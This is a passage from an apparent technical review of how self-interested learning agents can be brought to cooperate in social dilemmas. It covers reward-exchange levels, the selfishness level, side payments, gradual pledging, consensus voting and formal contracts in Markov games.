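The square brackets contain the change in agent *k*'s game reward when agent *i* cooperates (C) instead of defecting (D). Agent *i* receives the fraction $t_{ki}$ of that change, so the inequality requires that, after transfers, agent *i* never gains by defecting. In the two-player example, A's inequality is $3t_{BA} - t_{AA} \geq 0$ whatever B does. The smallest share kept is not a linear function of the shares, so we instead maximize a number $z$ that can be no larger than any of them, which has the same effect.

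In one three-player game whose payoffs follow no pattern, Willis and colleagues found a symmetrical level of 0.364 and a general level of 0.487. The program needs a full payoff table, which limits it to small groups. It has $2^{n-1}$ inequalities for each of the $n$ agents, one for each combination of the others' actions. On a laptop, the calculation took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen, roughly tripling with each added player. For thirty players, the table alone would contain about 30 billion numbers.

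The program maximizes the share kept by the agent that keeps the least, which can be hard on other agents. Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs in the running example and slightly lower its reward for defecting alone, so that the game still meets their definition. Both players can then keep half of their reward. The richer player needs to give only 1/18 of its reward to make the other cooperate, but it must also give away another 4/9, because it would gain by defecting if it kept that part. Both players end up with 6, although the richer one earned 9 and the other 3. Willis and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold such surplus reward and pay it only to players who cooperated, so that some of it could go back to the richer player without tempting it to defect.

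### More players, and who affects whom

To see how the level changes in larger groups, Willis and colleagues connect the players by a graph. Two connected players play the two-player game with each other, and each player chooses one action for all of its games. They work out four shapes:

| Who affects whom | Share each can keep, any matrix | 3 players | 7 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
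| Each player benefits one other, in a circle | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Everyone affects everyone equally | 3/(*n* + 2) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Everyone affects everyone, with the effect halving at each step around a circle | falls towards 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| One "tycoon" plays with everybody; the others play only with the tycoon | 3/(*n* + 2) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The table uses the payoffs of the running example. Under reward exchange, the level is 3/(*n* + 2) for all four shapes. More generally, if cooperating benefits the other player by $c$ and defecting gains the defector $d$, the level is $c/(c + (n-1)d)$.

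A matrix helps most where each agent depends mainly on a few neighbours. In the third shape, every player affects every other to some degree, but each needs to reward only the two closest to it, because more distant players get enough reason to cooperate from their own neighbours. When all players affect each other equally, each benefits less from another's cooperation as the group grows, and can offer less in return. The tycoon has to divide its reward among all the other players because it alone benefits from each of them. The others have more than enough reward to persuade the tycoon, and they can give the surplus to anyone but themselves.

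The level can fall as the number of players grows even if agents care no more about each partner. At a level of 3/(*n* + 2), an agent keeps three times as much of its reward as it gives to each other player, whether there are three players or a hundred. It keeps a smaller fraction in the larger game only because it shares with more partners. The ratio of what an agent keeps to what it gives each partner is often a better guide than $s$ when comparing games of different sizes.

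### Comparison with the selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had earlier measured the gap between individual and group interests differently. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total reward to each player's payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome that maximizes the total reward is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. A low selfishness level means that cooperation is easy, the opposite of a low self-interest level.

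If a game has only one best outcome, each tempting deviation from that outcome has a ratio of the deviating player's gain to the group's loss. The selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. In the running example, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the group's total by 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

Willis and colleagues object that this measure does not explain where the added reward would come from. The objection is weaker than it looks. Apt and Schäfer show that dividing all the new payoffs by $1 + n\alpha$ brings the total back to what it was. The result is exactly reward exchange, with each player keeping

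$$s = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+n\alpha}.$$

With two players and $\alpha = 1/2$, this gives 3/4, as before. For the linear public goods game, Apt and Schäfer find a selfishness level of $(1 - k/n)/(k-1)$, which converts to $k/n$.

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level differs from the measure of Willis and colleagues in two substantive ways. First, it uses a single number $\alpha$ for everyone, which cannot be adapted to the structure of a game, so it misses the solution to the cyclical game that needs less sharing. Second, it requires only that the best outcome be one equilibrium, possibly among several. Stag Hunt therefore has a selfishness level of 0, because two players who are already hunting together have no reason to stop. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, which rules out the equilibrium where both players forage. The gifting experiments showed that learning agents often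 end up in that equilibrium, so the stricter requirement is safer for them.

Equal sharing can't always meet the stricter requirement. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is 7 if exactly one player defects but only 6 if all three cooperate. If the players exchange rewards and each keep 3/5 of their own, all three of the best outcomes are equilibria, but the exchange treats the players identically and so can't settle which of them defects. A transfer matrix can settle this if the players choose the defector beforehand, but the general level is then only 3/11.

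Apt and Schäfer's results also show that larger groups are not always harder to bring to cooperation. The effect of group size depends on whether cooperators divide the benefit among the other players or give it in full to each. In their *n*-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost and gives the full benefit to every other player, so the selfishness level falls as the group grows. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the equivalent share kept stays at 3/4 for any number of players.

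Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each of $n$ players takes an amount $x_i$ of a resource and receives $x_i(1 - X)$, where $X$ is the total taken. The group does best when $X$ is one half. If a player then takes a small extra amount $e$, that player's gain is roughly proportional to $e$, but the group loses only $e^2$. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as $e$ shrinks, so no finite $\alpha$ removes the incentive to take more. Under reward exchange, the best outcome is an equilibrium only if the players share rewards equally, with $s = 1/n$.

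However, most of the benefit comes well before rewards are shared equally. If each player keeps a fraction $s$ of their own reward and all take equal amounts, the equilibrium total is $X = ns/(ns+1)$. Seven players who share nothing take 7/8 of the resource and achieve 44% of the best possible welfare. If they each keep 2/7 of their reward, twice the equal share, they take 2/3 of the resource and achieve 89%. How much the players must share therefore depends heavily on how close they want to get to the best outcome.

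### Estimating the level in a Markov game

Commons Harvest and Clean Up have no payoff table to calculate from. Agents can cooperate to any degree, and researchers can find out what a given $s$ leads to only by training agents with it. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues look for the largest $s$ at which separately trained agents collect about as much in total as they would with a common reward. Their procedure has five steps.

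1. **Add players gradually.** A single agent first learns the game alone. The researchers then add one player at a time until the group is complete, with every agent keeping all of its reward. This gives the agents a chance to learn how the game works before they have to deal with many others.
2. **Start from the selfish policies that result.** These are a deliberately difficult starting point. If agents abandon selfish habits once they share rewards, cooperation is probably where they would end up from other starting points too.
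3. **Lower *s* in stages.** The agents continue training while the researchers reduce the share they keep. At first an agent's own reward counts 20 times as much to it as each partner's. The factor then falls to 10, 5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.67 and 1.33, and in the last stage all rewards count equally. For seven players, these factors correspond to values of $s$ from 0.77 down to 0.14, or 1/7.
4. **Compare the stages statistically.** The researchers average the total reward over all training runs at each stage and take the stage with the highest average as the reference. They then apply Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group, to find the stages that did significantly worse. The estimate of $s^*$ is the largest $s$ that did not.
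5. **Check that the game is a social dilemma.** The researchers draw a Schelling diagram for a set of cooperative policies and a set of selfish ones.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, or 18 million steps in total. The researchers repeated the whole sequence with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. All agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Each agent had its own network, so different agents could learn different roles.

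### Results for the two gridworlds

The table shows the average total reward at the stages around the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets. The *p*-value is the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the one observed if the stage were no worse than the reference. The researchers counted a stage as worse if *p* was below 0.1.

| *s* | Commons Harvest | *p* | Clean Up | *p* |
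|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | below 0.01 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | reference | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | reference |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | – | – | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

Willis and colleagues conclude that $0.29 \leq s^* < 0.33$ in Commons Harvest and $0.25 \leq s^* < 0.29$ in Clean Up. Agents in both games must therefore share around 70% or more of their reward, but each still values its own apples at least twice as much as any one partner's.

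In Clean Up, reward exchange produced a division of labour. In a recorded run after training with it, one agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples, so all its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. Suppose a group like this collects 4,600 apples, split evenly among six harvesters, and every agent keeps a quarter of its reward and divides the rest evenly among the other six. The cleaner then receives an eighth of all the apples, or 575, and each harvester ends up with about 671. The cleaner still earns less than each harvester, but if it stopped cleaning, it would lose part of its income from all six.

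In Commons Harvest, the recovery was sharp, and all five runs had recovered by $s = 0.29$, but the seven agents together still collected less than a single agent did alone. With a common reward, all seven would have earned more if one had harvested the way the lone agent did while the other six stood in an empty corner. The procedure measures how much sharing this learning algorithm needs to reach the best result it can find, which may be well short of the best possible result. Another algorithm could need a different level of sharing.

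The range understates the uncertainty in the estimate for Clean Up. It excludes 0.29 because of a *p*-value of 0.06. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the same data would put Clean Up in the same range as Commons Harvest, so there is little evidence that the two games differ. Using only five runs also tends to raise the estimate, because the procedure treats a stage as good enough unless it can show that the stage is worse, which is harder with a small sample.

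Training time also complicates the estimates, because agents reach the lower values of $s$ only after training at all the higher ones, so some of the improvement could come from the extra practice. To check their estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups directly from policies that had learned alone, without adding players or lowering $s$ in stages. Groups that shared nothing did not learn to cooperate, while groups trained at the estimated level did, and they collected more than groups trained on a common reward. This supports the idea that agents learn better when their own work still noticeably affects what they receive. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated range also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The published level is therefore best read as enough sharing for agents to overcome selfish habits they have already learned, and agents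 without such habits may need less.

The grid of values is also coarse, with nothing between 0.29 and 0.33. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues include reward exchange among their standard algorithms and use an even coarser grid, weighting each partner's reward at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 times an agent's own. On that scale, the range for Commons Harvest is 0.33 to 0.4 and the range for Clean Up is 0.4 to 0.5, so both would fall between the first two settings.

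All of these experiments use equal sharing. The linear program cannot handle games of this size, and Willis and colleagues leave the general level for Markov games to future work. Other researchers, though, have let agents learn a sharing matrix during training. A general level would matter most in games where agents have different abilities or affect only their neighbours. Neither level shows whether each agent would agree to give up that much reward.

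### Schelling diagrams and the mushroom game

In the symmetrical three-player game, an agent that cooperates earns 0, 1.5 or 3 when none, one or two of the others cooperate, and an agent that defects earns 1, 2.5 or 4. A Schelling diagram plots these payoffs as two lines against the number of other cooperators. The line for defecting is always higher by 1, so an agent always earns more by defecting. But everyone prefers mutual cooperation, where each earns 3 (the right end of the cooperating line), to mutual defection, where each earns 1 (the left end of the defecting line). A third line shows the group's total, which has to rise with every additional cooperator for the game to count as a social dilemma.

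For the gridworlds, Willis and colleagues took the cooperative policies from a training run at $s^*$ and the selfish ones from a run without sharing, then averaged the rewards of each mixture over 225 episodes. In Commons Harvest, the selfish policies usually took the last apple in a patch and always earned more than the cooperative ones, while the total reward rose with every added cooperator. Clean Up also passed the test. Both kinds of policy cleaned the river, but the cooperative ones started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. The total reward jumped from one cooperator to two because a single agent cannot reduce the pollution.

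Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, was not a social dilemma, although it looked like one. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all the players, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, which allows agents to punish each other. An agent gets 1 from eating a red mushroom and only 0.4 from eating a green one, so it seems better off choosing red.

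When Willis and colleagues lowered $s$ in this game, the total reward fell slightly, which was the first sign that selfishness was not the problem. For the Schelling diagram, they compared agents trained with players added one at a time and agents trained with all five players from the start. Neither group shared any reward, but the first group ate more of the mushrooms that benefit everyone. The total reward was highest when four agents followed the first group's policy and one followed the second's, so the game failed the first condition for a social dilemma. In most mixtures, an agent also earned more for itself by following the first group's policy.

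With five players, an agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gives up 0.6 at once. But eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so the agent later receives 0.4 each time another player eats one of the new green mushrooms. These rewards come so many steps later that PPO doesn't credit them to the original choice when training starts with five players. An agent that starts alone learns to eat green mushrooms because it receives the full 2 from each, and only 1 from a red one. It keeps eating them in larger groups, where the immediate reward is smaller but eating green still brings more reward over time.

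The diagram covers only the policies that the researchers put into it. Both sets of policies came from agents trained purely for their own reward. A policy devoted to eating blue mushrooms, which give the eater no direct reward, might behave differently.

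## Whether self-interested agents would commit to share

The self-interest level determines how much reward agents would need to share for cooperation to be in each agent's interest, but the agents or their owners still have to agree to share that much. Each owner will compare the reward its agent would get by committing with what it would get by refusing, perhaps while the others commit. Choosing how much to share is therefore itself a game, which the players settle before the main game begins.

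### Mechanism design without a designer

Agents that share reward have to do for themselves what a central designer, such as an auction house or a government, does in textbook mechanism design:

| | Central designer | Sharing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the payments | The designer, for everyone | Each agent for its own reward, or all of them by agreement |
| Who funds them | The designer's budget, or charges that it imposes on the players | The givers, out of their game rewards |
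| Who may refuse | Nobody, or only players who stay out of the game altogether | Any agent may give nothing |
| What someone must observe | The outcome, and often the players' private preferences, which the designer must get them to report honestly | The giver's true reward if it gives a fraction; the recipient's actions if it pays for behaviour |
| What enforces the payments | The designer's control of the rules | A commitment made before play, which a court, a platform or shared software must uphold |

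Without a designer, nobody can impose a good arrangement on players who would prefer a different one.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a case in between. Their outside party cannot change the rules, forbid actions or take money from anyone. It can only promise extra payments for particular outcomes, and the players trust it to pay. It chooses promises that make each player's part in a desired outcome $z$ dominant. The least it must actually pay, once the players do as it wishes, is

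$$k(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is player *i*'s payoff, $x_i$ is any action open to that player, and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do in the desired outcome. The price is thus the total of what each player could gain by abandoning that outcome alone. For mutual cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 + 1 = 2, and the players' total game reward rises from 2 to 6.

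If the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, an outsider can bring it about without paying anything. In the Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues used, a player who hunts alone gets −6 and a player who forages gets 1. Suppose a trusted outsider promises 7 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting is then never worse than foraging, and it is better when the other player hunts too, so both hunt and the outsider pays nothing. The promise insures players against hunting alone, unlike the gifts in their experiment, which were unconditional.

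The players could make such promises to each other, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the payments would again cancel out. This does not show whether a selfish player would choose to make the promise.

### Choosing shares before play

Suppose that before the running Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B each publicly bind themselves to give away a fraction of their game reward, $t_A$ and $t_B$. They choose at the same time, see each other's choice, and then play. By the same reasoning as for reward exchange, but with shares that may now differ, player *i* cooperates when the other player's share $t_j$ satisfies

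$$3t_j \geq 1 - t_i,$$

assuming that a player who is indifferent cooperates. Both shares encourage player *i* to cooperate. The share it receives gives it a stake in the other's reward, and the share it gives away leaves it less of what it would gain by defecting.

If neither player shares anything, each gets 1. This is not an equilibrium because, as the first section showed, A gains by committing to share even if B does not. Giving B one third of its reward is just enough to make B cooperate, and it leaves A with 8/3 and B with 4/3.

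A's best answer to a share $t_B$ is the smallest share that makes B cooperate, which is $(1 - t_B)/3$. Giving more is a waste, and giving less loses B's cooperation, which costs A far more than it saves. B reasons in the same way. Both shares are best answers to each other only when each is one quarter:

| A gives | B gives | Who cooperates | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither | 1 | 1 |
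| 1/3 | 0 | B | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | Both | 3 | 3 |
| 1/5 | 1/4 | Neither | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | Both | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Selfish players thus reach the self-interest level of 3/4 on their own. They also reach it if A commits first and B responds, because A's best opening share is still one quarter. But the equilibrium shares are only just large enough to sustain cooperation. If A gives a fifth instead of a quarter, both players defect, so a small error in estimating the payoffs could end cooperation. Neither player has a reason to share more as a safety margin, since the extra reward would go to the other.

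The result also depends on how much cooperation helps the other player. If cooperating gives them $c$ instead of 3, while defecting still gains 1, each player must give away at least $1/(c+1)$ of its reward for both to cooperate.

| Cooperating gives the other player | Share each must give | Is "nobody shares" an equilibrium? | Is mutual sharing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | No | Yes |
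| 1.5 | 2/5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 | 5/11 | Yes | No |

With a benefit of 1.5, A would have to give up two thirds of its reward to make B cooperate. It would earn 2.5 but keep only 0.83, less than the 1 it gets without sharing, so neither player wants to share first. With a benefit of 1.2, the players could not sustain mutual sharing even if they had already reached it. Each would have 1.2 while both shared, but a player who stopped sharing would get 1 from the game and 5/11 from the other player, or about 1.45 in total. An agreement that binds both players or neither would still work, since each prefers 1.2 to 1.

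Larger groups can have trouble starting for the same reason. In the symmetrical three-player version of the example, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the others. A would have to give B two thirds of its reward to win B's cooperation, and would again be left with 0.83. It would not have enough reward to persuade both B and C. In the cyclical version, a cooperator gives all 3 to one player, who can give away one third of its reward and keep 8/3, as in the two-player game. Separate commitments therefore work best where each agent depends heavily on one other, and a group needs a joint agreement where benefits spread widely.

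### Giving away fixed amounts

These results depend on the players sharing a fraction of their reward. In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), each agent instead chooses an amount to give away, which the others divide equally. These payments work like the budget-balanced gifts that Wang and colleagues analysed, so giving nothing is dominant and the recipients' incentives do not change. If A instead gives a fraction of its reward, B can increase the payment by helping A.

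The paper's opening example shows the difference. Two agents, yellow and blue, see a coin worth 1 to yellow and 2 to blue. If both go for it, each gets it half the time, so yellow expects 0.5 and blue expects 1. Belzner and colleagues suggest that yellow could stand aside for a payment of 1, which would leave each with 1. But if blue pays unconditionally, yellow can take the payment and still compete for the coin. Yellow then expects 1.5 and blue expects 0.

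Belzner and colleagues tested sharing in simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 producers. Each producer gains by producing more but lowers the price for everyone. Some producers could share and the rest could not. Groups with more sharers earned more in total, but within a group, producers that did not share earned more than those that did. Belzner and colleagues conclude that there is no rational answer to whether a selfish agent should share.

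The payoffs imply that a self-interested agent should share nothing. The simulated agents kept sharing anyway, and the set-up may explain why. Each agent drew the amount it shared from a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least 0.2. The program counted negative amounts as zero and capped amounts at the agent's reward. In the simpler market, ten producers with equal output earn at most 0.1 each, so chance alone would often make a sharer give away its whole reward. The other agents would then benefit from keeping that agent's reward high, much as they would under reward exchange, which could explain why total reward rose.

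The comparison between sharers and non-sharers is also weaker evidence of a dilemma than it looks, because it compares them in groups with the same number of sharers, but an agent that stops sharing reduces that number. The payoffs themselves are stronger evidence against fixed gifts than these simulations are.

### Promising payments that depend on the outcome

One remedy is to pay only if the recipient cooperates. The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic argument for this. If A gains more from B's cooperation than B loses by cooperating, some payment in between will leave both better off, so players who can bargain freely should reach an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) tested this argument in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, the working paper behind the 2005 result mentioned earlier. In their model, players can promise any payment for any combination of actions. They make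 their promises simultaneously, everyone sees them, and a court enforces them.

Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. Each player uses its promises to try to get the outcome that is best for itself, which may not be best for the group.

In the quarter-share equilibrium, for example, each player gives the other a quarter of its reward. Suppose B still does this, but A instead promises to pay B slightly more than 0.75 whenever B cooperates, which is just enough to make B cooperate. A now keeps the whole 1 that it gains by defecting and loses only 0.75, a quarter of the 3 that B loses. So A defects and ends up with almost 3.25, while B gets about 0.75. Paying B to cooperate doesn't weaken A's temptation to defect, whereas giving away a share of its own reward would have. Quarter shares are therefore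 stable only if the players can't choose another kind of contract.

Jackson and Wilkie's own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about a public good. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of two players, a second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing costs 5:

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A can promise B slightly more than 1 for contributing, contribute nothing itself, and end up with nearly 3. B's own promises cannot prevent this, because A can cancel them by also promising to return whatever B pays it. B can do the same to A, so each player can secure nearly 3 against any definite promises by the other. Mutual contribution gives them only 4 in total, so no pair of definite promises that leads both to contribute can be an equilibrium.

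In the running example, the same trick earns a player just under 3 (4 from defecting on a cooperator, minus a payment of slightly more than 1), which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay 1 for the other's cooperation, those promises can therefore last, though both players are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Whether separate promises fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on its payoffs. They fail in the public-goods version because a contribution is worth less when the other player also contributes.

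Promises can even damage a game that was working well. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give a variant of Chicken in which A swerving while B goes straight is an equilibrium and has the highest total reward, 3:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

A now promises to pay B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight. That outcome would leave A with −19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight becomes dominant for A. B then has to swerve, and A gets 2 instead of 1, while the total falls to 2. The apparently generous promise works as a threat to go straight, so A never pays the 20.

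Jackson and Wilkie conclude that mechanism design becomes secondary where free contracting leads to efficient outcomes, as in some versions of the tragedy of the commons. Where it does not, they expect outside institutions to appear, such as mutually binding arbitration or limits on which contracts players may write. A rule that allows agents only to share fractions of their reward would be one such limit. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that timing can also help, since two players who take turns making offers can sustain more of a certain type of efficiency than players who make them simultaneously.

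### Pledging in small steps

Geffner and colleagues limit how quickly players can commit instead of what they can promise. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Each player pledges payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a small cap $\delta$ per outcome. It can pledge to pay another player or to destroy the reward, which they call burning.
2. The pledges become public and binding, and the payoffs change accordingly.
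3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. A single vote to stop ends the pledging.
4. The players play the game with all the payments pledged so far.

The cap prevents A's threat from working in Chicken. A needs to lower its payoff for swerving from 1 to below −10, which takes at least twelve rounds if the cap is 1 per round. B can vote to stop after the first round, when the original equilibrium still holds.

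In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the cap is 0.5. In each round, both players pledge to burn another 0.5 if they defect on a cooperator. Over three rounds, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator falls from 4 to 3.5, then 3, then 2.5. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, so it is now an equilibrium. Both players vote to stop and then cooperate, so neither has to burn anything.

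If a player skips a pledge or pledges something else, the other stops the process and defects. This threat is credible because mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, and a single pledge of at most 0.5 per outcome cannot reverse that order. A player who deviates in this way therefore gets at most 1 instead of 3.

Burning the penalty for defecting, instead of giving it to the victim, preserves the threat that keeps the players to the plan. If the victim received the penalty, then after three rounds a player who cooperated with a defector would get 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting, and mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium.

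Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach works for any game with a known, finite set of actions and a *non-degenerate* Nash equilibrium. For any division of the highest possible total reward that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, there is a cap above zero at which the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those rewards. *Subgame perfect* means that the players' strategies remain best responses at every point, even after someone has departed from the plan, so the equilibrium doesn't rest on empty threats. In the running example, the players can reach any division of 6 that leaves each with more than 1.

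The result nearly matches what the players could achieve if each could cancel everyone's promises after seeing them. Geffner and colleagues consider that power unrealistic, because it would let a player void other people's binding contracts. Under their protocol, a player can stop further pledges but cannot undo those already made.

Gradual pledging can also protect a player whom a single offer would exploit. In another of their games, the only equilibrium gives both players 0, and the best outcome gives A 10 and B −3. If B alone changed its action from that outcome, it would get −2. A can therefore make the outcome an equilibrium by paying B only 1, which leaves B with −2 instead of the original 0. With six pledges of 1, the players can instead end with 4 for A and 3 for B. If A stops paying early, both return to the original equilibrium.

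An equilibrium is non-degenerate, roughly, if every unused action would earn its player strictly less, and if any players who randomise have only one set of probabilities that keeps them indifferent. Small pledges cannot remove a non-degenerate equilibrium. Without this condition, the protocol can fail at any cap. Geffner and colleagues construct a game in which two players get 5 each in equilibrium but could get 6 each. One player can destroy the equilibrium with an arbitrarily small pledge and get at least 9, leaving the other with about 2.

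The theorem also has limits for agents that must learn. It covers only games played once with known payoffs, and the proof shows that a suitable cap exists without giving a practical way to calculate it. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks. Most importantly, agents may not find a good equilibrium even if one exists. Many divisions of the reward are possible, and each player prefers one that favours itself. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains. They also argue that bad equilibria of the protocol must stay close to the original equilibria, because any player can end the pledging after one small round. An independent learner that follows the slope of its current reward has no obvious way to discover a three-round plan backed by a threat.

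Agents that can reason about the game in words may do better. *CoopEval* tested six language models on four social dilemmas. The models always defected when they played the unmodified games once. They cooperated most when they could agree on contracts for payments or hand their decisions to a mediator, and many gave self-interest as one reason for their choices. This is evidence that selfish agents will accept commitments that benefit them, although these games had small payoff tables that the models could read.

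### Deciding together, with a veto

Some groups choose a joint plan instead of separate actions, as when automated vehicles agree on a common route. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies agents that sign contracts and then vote on a plan. A contract moves reward between agents depending on which plan wins. Under the consensus rule, a plan wins only if every agent ranks it first; otherwise the group carries out a default plan.

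In Kavner's example, five agents choose between the default and a plan with a higher total:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default plan | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Better plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Better plan after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Agent 5 promises 2 to agent 1 and 1 each to agents 3 and 4 if the better plan wins. Now nobody loses under that plan, so all five vote for it. Kavner proves that under consensus, the agents can always find contracts and votes that select a plan with the highest total and that no group of them can profitably overturn. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of agents times the number of plans.

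This stability is stronger than that of a Nash equilibrium, which rules out only gains by one agent acting alone. Kavner's proof covers coalitions that rewrite their members' promises and coordinate their votes, while everyone else votes honestly on the new payoffs. The veto limits these coalitions because they cannot get a plan adopted if it leaves an outsider worse off than another plan on offer.

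An efficient outcome can still be divided unequally. In the example, agent 5 takes the entire gain of 4. If it gave agent 1 more than 2, it could later withdraw the excess without losing agent 1's vote, so a contract that gave agent 1 more would not be stable. The conditions that make the decision secure therefore tend to limit recipients to the least they would accept.

Kavner contrasts the result with Green and Laffont's 1977 theorem that, in general, no mechanism with transferable money can choose the best outcome, balance its budget and make honesty every participant's best strategy. Kavner's contracts achieve the first two by requiring stability against coalitions instead of honesty. The construction takes every agent's preferences as given, so it doesn't solve the problem of getting selfish agents to reveal them.

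Consensus can also produce much of the cooperation that otherwise requires reward sharing. If the players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example could vote on a binding joint plan, both would choose mutual cooperation without sharing rewards, because each would receive 3 instead of 1. The vote would remove each player's option of defecting alone. In Clean Up or Commons Harvest, each agent controls its own moves, so a vote to cooperate would need separate enforcement.

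For other voting rules, Kavner proves only that a stable result must have the highest total and gives a test that rules out some ways of overturning it. Even under consensus, the number of plans can become unmanageable, since ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint plans for a single step. The model also assumes that an agent will join any arrangement that leaves it no worse off. Kavner notes that an agent offered 1 while its partner gets 1,000 might refuse and hold out for a plan that gives them 2 and 100, even though its total is much lower.

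## Contracts that tie payments to behaviour

A formal contract is a binding agreement, made before play, that sets how much reward agents will transfer to one another for particular actions in particular states. It takes effect only if everyone accepts it, so no agent risks committing alone. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) add such contracts to Markov games and train agents to propose them, vote on them and play under them.

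### Proposing, voting and playing

Their contracting stage comes before the first step of the game:

1. One agent proposes a contract. It sets the transfers for each combination of state and actions, and it can include a *signing payment*, which changes hands as soon as the contract takes effect. The transfers always add up to zero.
2. The agents accept or refuse. A single refusal cancels the contract.
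3. The agents play the game. If they all accepted, the transfers change their rewards at every step. If not, they play for their ordinary game rewards.

An agent under contract can still take any action. It can defect, but it can't avoid paying for it.

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 2. Their contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. With A's payoff first, the outcomes are:

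| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, defecting is dominant and each player gets −2. With it, a player facing a cooperator gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting, while a player facing a defector gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is now dominant, so each player gets −1 and nobody pays anything. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains only 1 by defecting when there is no contract. Both players have a reason to accept, since each gets −2 if either refuses.

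Joint acceptance also helps where separate commitments fail. In the version of the running example where cooperating gives the other player only 1.2, a contract that fines defectors slightly more than 1 also makes cooperating the dominant strategy, and neither player can withdraw while the other stays bound.

### Why a selfish proposer wants the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general result for Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts, the agents play a joint policy that maximises social welfare. The result needs a single proposer, binding contracts, and a set of possible contracts that includes every transfer rule with payments up to

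$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that an agent can receive in one step. This is the most an agent could earn over the whole game. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 times the largest single reward.

The proof uses a *forcing contract*. The proposer picks a joint policy with the highest possible total reward and writes a contract that requires no payments while everyone follows the policy. An agent that departs from it pays a fine of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is meant to exceed anything the agent could gain by departing. If rewards can be negative, an agent might gain up to twice that amount, so a larger limit on payments would be safer, but the reasoning stays the same.

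The proposer then uses signing payments to collect the gains. Another agent *j* will accept as long as it gets at least $V_j$, the value it expects if the contract fails. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total, the most the proposer can get is

$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq \text{proposer}} V_j.$$

The proposer cannot change the $V_j$ and keeps the entire improvement, so it gets the most by proposing the outcome with the largest total for the group.

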